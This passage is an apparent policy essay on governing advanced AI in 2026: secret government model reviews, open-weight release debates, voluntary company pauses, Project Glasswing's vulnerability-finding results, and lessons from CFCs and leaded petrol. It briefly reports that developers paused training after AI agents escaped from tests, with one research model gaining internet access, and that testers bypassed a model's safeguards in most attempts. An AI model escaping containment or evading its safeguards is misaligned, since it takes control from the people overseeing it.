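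In practice, a company may find it hard to refuse a government request. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved some of the partners one by one, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The article also reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for clear and transparent rules.

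The public debate about open-weight models just before the August meeting was almost entirely among companies. Some officials had talked of restricting Chinese models, and on 22 July nearly 200 start-ups asked the government not to ban them. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. ComplexDiscovery reports that the letter began with 25 signatories and had 77 within days, including OpenAI and Google. Amodei did not sign. He replied that Anthropic had never wanted a ban, but that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo safety tests.

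MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks this campaign helped to win the exemption. If so, the debate was useful by all three tests. The decision was still open, the companies understood the subject, and officials listened to them. But the debate was narrow, because many of the signatories sell open models, the chips to run them or products built on them. The people who might suffer from an attack had no comparable organisation, and they could not comment on the framework because they had not seen it.

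MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a mistake, but objects that a developer's plan to publish a model's weights is no reason to skip a safety review. The opposing argument is that a voluntary review could never have covered the models that worried Washington most, because it depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). MacCarthy would therefore make the review a condition of selling any model in the United States. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the review to open models.

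Critics on both sides of American politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Nolan (2026) quotes both in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* and reports that smaller developers feared customers would prefer "government-approved" models from large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from left and right wanted the framework published.

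The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. That reason does not justify secrecy about which kinds of model the review covers, who conducts it or what happens when a model does badly. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would move oversight of frontier models to a civilian framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argued that people could see and question that oversight there.

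### From the pause letter to company delays

Some people have tried to address slow regulation by asking developers to slow down. In March 2023, a week after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so that developers and policymakers could work on safety and regulation. About 30,000 people had signed by that summer, but no leading developer announced a pause.

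A six-month pause would have been too short to pass a law, since the EU still needed nine months to agree on the text of the AI Act. It could have allowed time for a citizens' assembly or some safety tests. The institute's October 2025 statement instead called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The statement did not explain how anyone would measure public support.

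Developers paused some work in 2026 after their agents escaped from tests. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

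On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic would put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's researchers can keep making progress during the delay, and its competitors don't have to stop, which may explain much of the difference. The estimate comes from a model of future progress, so the true figure could be very different, but even ten times the estimate would be less than a month. The delay could be more valuable for what Anthropic does during that time. For example, if better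 security prevents someone from stealing a model's weights, Anthropic could still withdraw that model later.

Each company decided when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again, and the public had no formal part in any of these pauses. A voluntary pause can give regulators a little time, but they cannot rely on it.

Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal risk, because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict supply. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in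 November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The subscribers may well lose, since several executives can favour the same policy without having agreed on anything. But the lawsuit could discourage executives from speaking openly, and the public needs to hear from them because they know the most about unreleased models. Asking the government for a rule is safer for them than agreeing among themselves to slow down, because American antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby together. A compulsory rule would also remove the need for such an agreement.

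### Does the law always lag?

The timetable of the AI Act seems to confirm the common complaint that the law lags behind technology, which the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the "law-lag narrative". In The New Atlantis, Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argue that this narrative is misleading because it hides from the public that governments helped to create the AI boom.

Since 2017 many governments have published strategies to get AI out of laboratories and into the economy. Canada and France did so early, and Britain offered tax breaks. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. Even the EU's AI Act has the declared aim of giving people the confidence to use AI. If people believe that the state only reacts to AI, they will debate how to limit its harm but not whether public money should be speeding up the technology.

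Governments also influence AI as customers. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove. A presidential memorandum that June required national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier could disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. Such conditions can affect how companies build their models long before a legislature votes on regulation.

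Existing law also applies to a new technology from its first day. The June executive order told prosecutors to prioritize AI hacking cases under existing computer-crime laws. Someone who loses money because a company was careless with its chatbot can sue without waiting for an AI law, although courts may take years to settle who is liable. New liability rules can stall like any others. The European Commission proposed some for AI in 2022 and abandoned them in 2025.

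Doezema and Frahm are right that people could have debated these decisions earlier. But early funding decisions face the information problem. Canadians who discussed their country's strategy in 2017 could not have known that AI agents would break into other companies nine years later. They could have asked for some of the money to go to safety research without predicting this. Public grants also give governments little influence over privately funded developers.

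The AI Act partly supports the critique. The Commission published its proposal 19 months before ChatGPT's release and left out general-purpose AI, though there was still plenty of time to include it. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, so a well-informed critic could have challenged the omission in 2021.

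## What can still be decided once a capability is widely held

People who first hear of a capability when the model's weights are already being downloaded are too late to keep it scarce, unlike critics of the AI Act in 2021. But the weights do no harm until someone uses them against someone else, and a society can still make decisions about both the users and their targets.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a new AI system to serious damage into five stages. A developer builds the system, it spreads, somebody uses it in a potentially harmful way, the first harm occurs, and that harm has wider effects. Most proposals about advanced AI deal with the first two stages. Bernardi and colleagues focus more on the other three, where society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy their effects. They call this adaptation,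 and compare it to how countries prepare for a warmer climate while also cutting emissions.

In the invented case of the voice-copying model, anyone can get a copy from November on. Parliament can still avoid some harmful use by paying for more investigators to deter fraudsters. Banks can defend their customers by no longer accepting a voice as proof of identity. If a pensioner still loses her savings, a compensation scheme can remedy the loss before she falls behind with the rent.

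### Five decisions that remain open

Criminal law can cover what people do with a model even when nobody controls its distribution. It deters an identifiable employer much better than a gang in another country. The public is well placed to debate borderline cases that require little technical knowledge, such as whether a comedian should be free to copy a minister's voice, or whether a security researcher may break into a hospital's network without permission to prove that it can be done.

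Liability makes somebody pay for the damage, which gives that person or company a reason to prevent it. After an attack with an open-weight model, a court could hold liable the developer who published it, a company that removed its safeguards, or the maker of the software the attacker exploited. Legislators have to decide how far each one's duty extends. Volunteers write much of the free software that businesses rely on, and most people would probably not want to sue them for an honest mistake. If volunteers are exempt, somebody else has to pay to find and fix their mistakes.

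Protecting likely targets helps no matter which model an attacker uses. A bank that asks for a second proof of identity is safer from human impersonators as well as AI ones. But a small hospital may not be able to afford the protections that a bank can. Engineers can say what each protection costs, but the public should decide who gets help first and how much of it taxpayers fund.

Many harms also require something that can't be downloaded. A fraudster needs the money to leave the victim's account, so banks could hold large payments to new recipients for a day. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus would need materials, and governments can require companies that make custom DNA to check their customers and orders. These measures delay honest people and reduce their privacy somewhat, and the public can debate how much of each to accept.

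Finally, people can still set limits on the next frontier model. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, OpenAI's newer models remained under OpenAI's control. Even if the public debated June's capabilities too late, it could still decide how long defenders should have access to December's capabilities before everyone else does.

### Non-proliferation or resilience

Some people think all this is too little for the worst dangers. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue for non-proliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. They want governments to track advanced chips, developers to guard their models' weights against theft, and models to have safeguards that stop them from helping with attacks.

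In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind nonproliferation. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or create a biological weapon, that some people would try, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. But she objects that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. She compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough garden, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls that tried to hold back a fixed AI capability forever would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

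The best reply is that some defences take years. A hospital can change its passwords in a week, but it may need several years to replace old equipment, and a new vaccine can take even longer. If one attack could kill a million people, even an expensive delay of two years might be worth it. Toner largely agrees about short delays. She supports keeping the newest models private for a time, and says many advocates of non-proliferation want only a year or two of delay when she presses them. She disagrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang because they want the restrictions to last indefinitely.

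Toner would use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads, to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. Governments could teach power station operators about AI attacks, get better defensive tools into ordinary software, and plan how the economy would recover from a large attack. For biological threats, they could stockpile protective equipment and improve outbreak detection.

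Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together, and that it can end without any new release if somebody finds a way to make existing open models much better at hacking. She is also much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of criminals with new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. There is therefore still a strong case for controlling frontier models whatever happens to older ones, and Toner thinks this is more realistic than controlling the older ones.

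Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI, since the controls will sometimes fail. Meta's Llama model, for instance, leaked onto the internet a week after the company offered it to researchers. For an attack on infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues give examples such as better detection of intruders, spare capacity and plans for rapid repair, though they do not claim that each would work. The main weakness of relying on remedies is that they cannot reverse deaths. A government can rerun a corrupted election or compensate a fraud victim, but it can do nothing comparable for someone who died when a hospital lost power. Protection against the gravest harms therefore depends almost entirely on avoidance and defence.

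The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further towards ordinary policymaking in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to rely on resilience against catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be normal, because the main problems would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

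This may not hold for misuse, because attackers and defenders can adopt AI at different speeds. A hospital has to find the money, test new software and train its staff, while a criminal gang can download a model in an evening. Slow adoption across the economy would then help attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the gang also has to turn the model's abilities into a profitable crime, which takes other skills and some luck. Both points are plausible, and evidence from 2026 bears on them.

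### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

Project Glasswing is the nearest thing so far to a deliberate test of an adaptation buffer. Some of the selected defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, and in September Anthropic's researchers judged that models with similar abilities "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). By their assessment, the public buffer lasted a little under five months, from the project's announcement to the release of GLM-5.3. On 2 June Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months, but the first open-weight one came in less than three.

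In the first month of the search, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after criminals had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls.

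Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. There the repairs lagged far behind:

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found so far | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 75 of the 530 serious ones reported |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 or 421, depending on which of Anthropic's records is right |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 in Anthropic's public ledger |
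| 30 November | Not stated | 629 of 5,087 in a separate tally |

The September figures come from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the November figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The last row is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and so competes for the same customers' attention. He calls the record a staggering failure because 217 is only 0.6% of 37,966. That is too harsh, since nobody had yet checked most of the possible flaws or told the maintainers about them. Of the flaws in the late November tally, 12% had a confirmed fix. Even so, when the first comparable open-weight model appeared, open-source maintainers had repaired a few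 hundred flaws at most, and thousands were waiting.

The work could go only as fast as people could confirm that each flaw was real, explain it to the maintainers and write a fix that broke nothing else. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that by October it had found over 29,000 possible flaws and its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. The new service sends reports straight to projects that ask for them, so the maintainers do the checking instead of Anthropic. By early November, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all minor.

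The large companies did much better. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 Glasswing members, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the members more than doubled the number of flaws they made public, an increase of about 36 per firm each month, and took no longer than before to fix flaws that others reported. Other companies benefited too, because independent researchers who had searched only the members' software, usually for a reward, now reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

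Mosk also looked at attacks. Before Glasswing, attackers exploited 1.4% of the members' published flaws within a month, and afterwards this share fell by about two-thirds. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because members published more flaws. The result does show that publishing the extra flaws brought no extra attacks, which had been a worry. It doesn't show how many attacks would have happened without the repairs, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed them.

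Installing security fixes promptly matters a great deal, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after a fix was published but before it reached users.

The period after the buffer brought neither a catastrophe nor a clear success. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April, since little had happened in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious flaws and reported hacks followed, which people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He expects an expensive period of repairs,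 and points out that finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack. A single month is weak evidence either that open models are safe or that they caused October's trouble. Many of October's events were discoveries of flaws, which defenders also make.

### Who chose the defenders

Anthropic (2026) named eleven Project Glasswing partners besides itself, all American organisations whose software or services a vast number of people use. This was a sensible way to protect many people quickly. But power, water and health care were poorly represented until 2 June, when the company added about 150 organisations after working with its partners, software maintainers, the security industry and the US government, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new organisations had less than three months before GLM-5.3's weights became public. Anthropic did not name them,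 and its account does not mention consulting the public.

Anthropic could hardly have organised a citizens' assembly before the launch without revealing what the model could do. But between April and June, the public knew about the capability and the second group of members was still undecided. A public debate could then have considered whether hospitals should come before banks, what large companies owed to the volunteers whose code they use for free, and how the budget was divided. Anthropic promised $100 million in free use of its model but only $4 million to open-source security organisations, and the shortage turned out to be of people to make repairs.

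But the public would have needed better figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking everyone to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had good reason to hide the details of unrepaired flaws, but that reason does not apply to totals, and by September its totals differed by a factor of two.

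Chinese and Russian companies could not join, though their customers are no less exposed to attack. Z.ai made a related argument for publishing GLM-5.3, which Baptista and Chen report as the view that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few companies with closed models. Critics raised the usual objection that others can remove an open model's safeguards. In simulated tests by Anthropic, a competitor, attackers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

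### Late control of CFCs, leaded petrol and cigarettes

Societies have brought technologies under control long after they spread. It usually took decades:

| Technology | Early evidence or warning | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Chemists explained the threat to the ozone layer in 1974 | Rich countries largely ended production by 1996, and the rest by 2010 | 22 to 36 years |
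| Leaded petrol | Experts warned of poisoning in 1925 | The last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021 | 96 years |
| Cigarettes | Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950 | Smoking among American adults fell from 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022 | Still going on |

CFCs are the most encouraging case. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's supply, so governments knew whom to regulate. The companies could develop substitutes for use in refrigerators and spray cans, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, which gave the public something definite to fear. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. They could also check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists discovered this way that somebody was making one of the banned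 chemicals again, and later research traced much of it to eastern China.

Leaded petrol had a substitute from the start, but that was not enough to displace it while its makers could dispute the harm. Catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust, eventually helped in the United States. Most new cars had them from the mid-1970s, and lead ruins them, so drivers of those cars needed unleaded petrol. Studies then found that the lead in people's blood fell along with the lead in petrol, which made the harm much harder to deny.

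Governments taxed cigarettes, restricted advertising and banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants, but never took cigarettes off the market. Millions of people went on smoking at home. These measures worked slowly, and smokers kept dying in the meantime, but governments did not have to search homes or control each cigarette.

Few organisations can build the best open-weight models, so governments can regulate the next release even though they cannot undo the last. Similarly, stopping CFC production made sense even though the CFCs already in the air could not be recalled. Unlike CFCs, models can multiply after release, because anyone who has one can copy it for almost nothing. The harm is also harder to trace to its source, because air sampling cannot detect the copies and the victim of a computer break-in may never learn which model the attacker used.

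Substitutes solve only part of the problem. A closed service can give a hospital most of what it wants from an open model, though not the assurance that nobody will switch it off. Attackers want an open model precisely because nobody can switch it off, so a closed service won't replace it for them. The methods that worked on smoking would also work only on some users. Taxes and warnings could discourage a careless company from using copied voices in its advertisements, but a criminal gang will not respond to them. For attacks, the better comparison is the catalytic converter, which made leaded petrol less useful. A bank can similarly make voice copying less useful by not accepting voices as proof of identity.

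Rich countries took 22 years to end CFC production, which would be a very long time in AI. Some protections take much less time, and an agreement reached before a capability appeared would save the years of negotiation.

### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge concluded from cases like leaded petrol that, since people cannot foresee a technology's effects, they should stop relying on forecasts and prefer decisions they can correct. A decision is easy to correct if people would soon notice a mistake and could fix it quickly and cheaply, and if it would do little damage in the meantime. He also wanted societies to keep several options open, so that a mistake in one would not leave them stuck.

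Suppose a developer has a new model with strong hacking skills and does not know how dangerous publishing its weights would be. The choices look like this:

| | Publish now | Offer a closed service for six months, then decide | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| If publication would be dangerous | Nobody can recall the copies | The developer can cancel publication | The developer has avoided the danger |
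| If publication would be safe | Everyone benefits at once | Users wait six months | Users lose the benefits for good |
| How people would notice a mistake | From attacks, if they can trace them | From tests and monitored use | Probably never, because nobody sees the research that did not happen |

The middle choice fits Collingridge's remedy best, as a short delay often did in the earlier calculations about waiting and acting. Delaying a model whose abilities are already available elsewhere gains much less, so publishing it at once is reasonable.

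Permanent secrecy, a seemingly cautious choice, would also be hard to correct if everyone came to depend on three closed services. The foreign governments that lost access to Mythos in June because of an American order could not have lost a model on their own computers. Bernardi and colleagues list benefits of open models, including more innovation, outside scrutiny, and power spread among more companies and people. But people have already used open models to make sexual images of others without consent and images of child abuse. A debate about open release has to weigh these benefits and harms, and the right choice will differ from model to model.

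Enforcement can be just as hard to undo. An agency with the power to inspect private computers might use it for other purposes, and would have reasons to keep it after the danger had passed. Collingridge's remedy therefore favours restrictions that end on a fixed date unless a legislature renews them, and that apply to a few large developers instead of everyone with a computer. It also requires somebody to look for the losses that restrictions cause, such as a clinic having to work without a useful model, because the press does not report those losses.

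One rule about AI and hacking has already changed as the capability spread. Anthropic used to give software makers 90 days to repair a flaw before it published the details, because it assumed nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in that time. As models improved, others increasingly did. For reports made from January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The company acknowledges that this may put more pressure on already overloaded maintainers. If the change turns out to be a mistake, Anthropic can lengthen the period again within a day, whereas a legislature that had written the 90 days into law would need much longer to amend it.

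The remedy gives no guidance about a mistake that leaves nobody to correct it, except to avoid any choice that might lead there. It also works only if somebody uses the time a cautious choice provides. Z.ai's two-week delay in August was easy to correct in principle, since the company could still have kept the weights. But the American government's testers published their assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights were released. The delay would have served the public only if the testers had been given access to the model in August and Z.ai had agreed to wait for their results.
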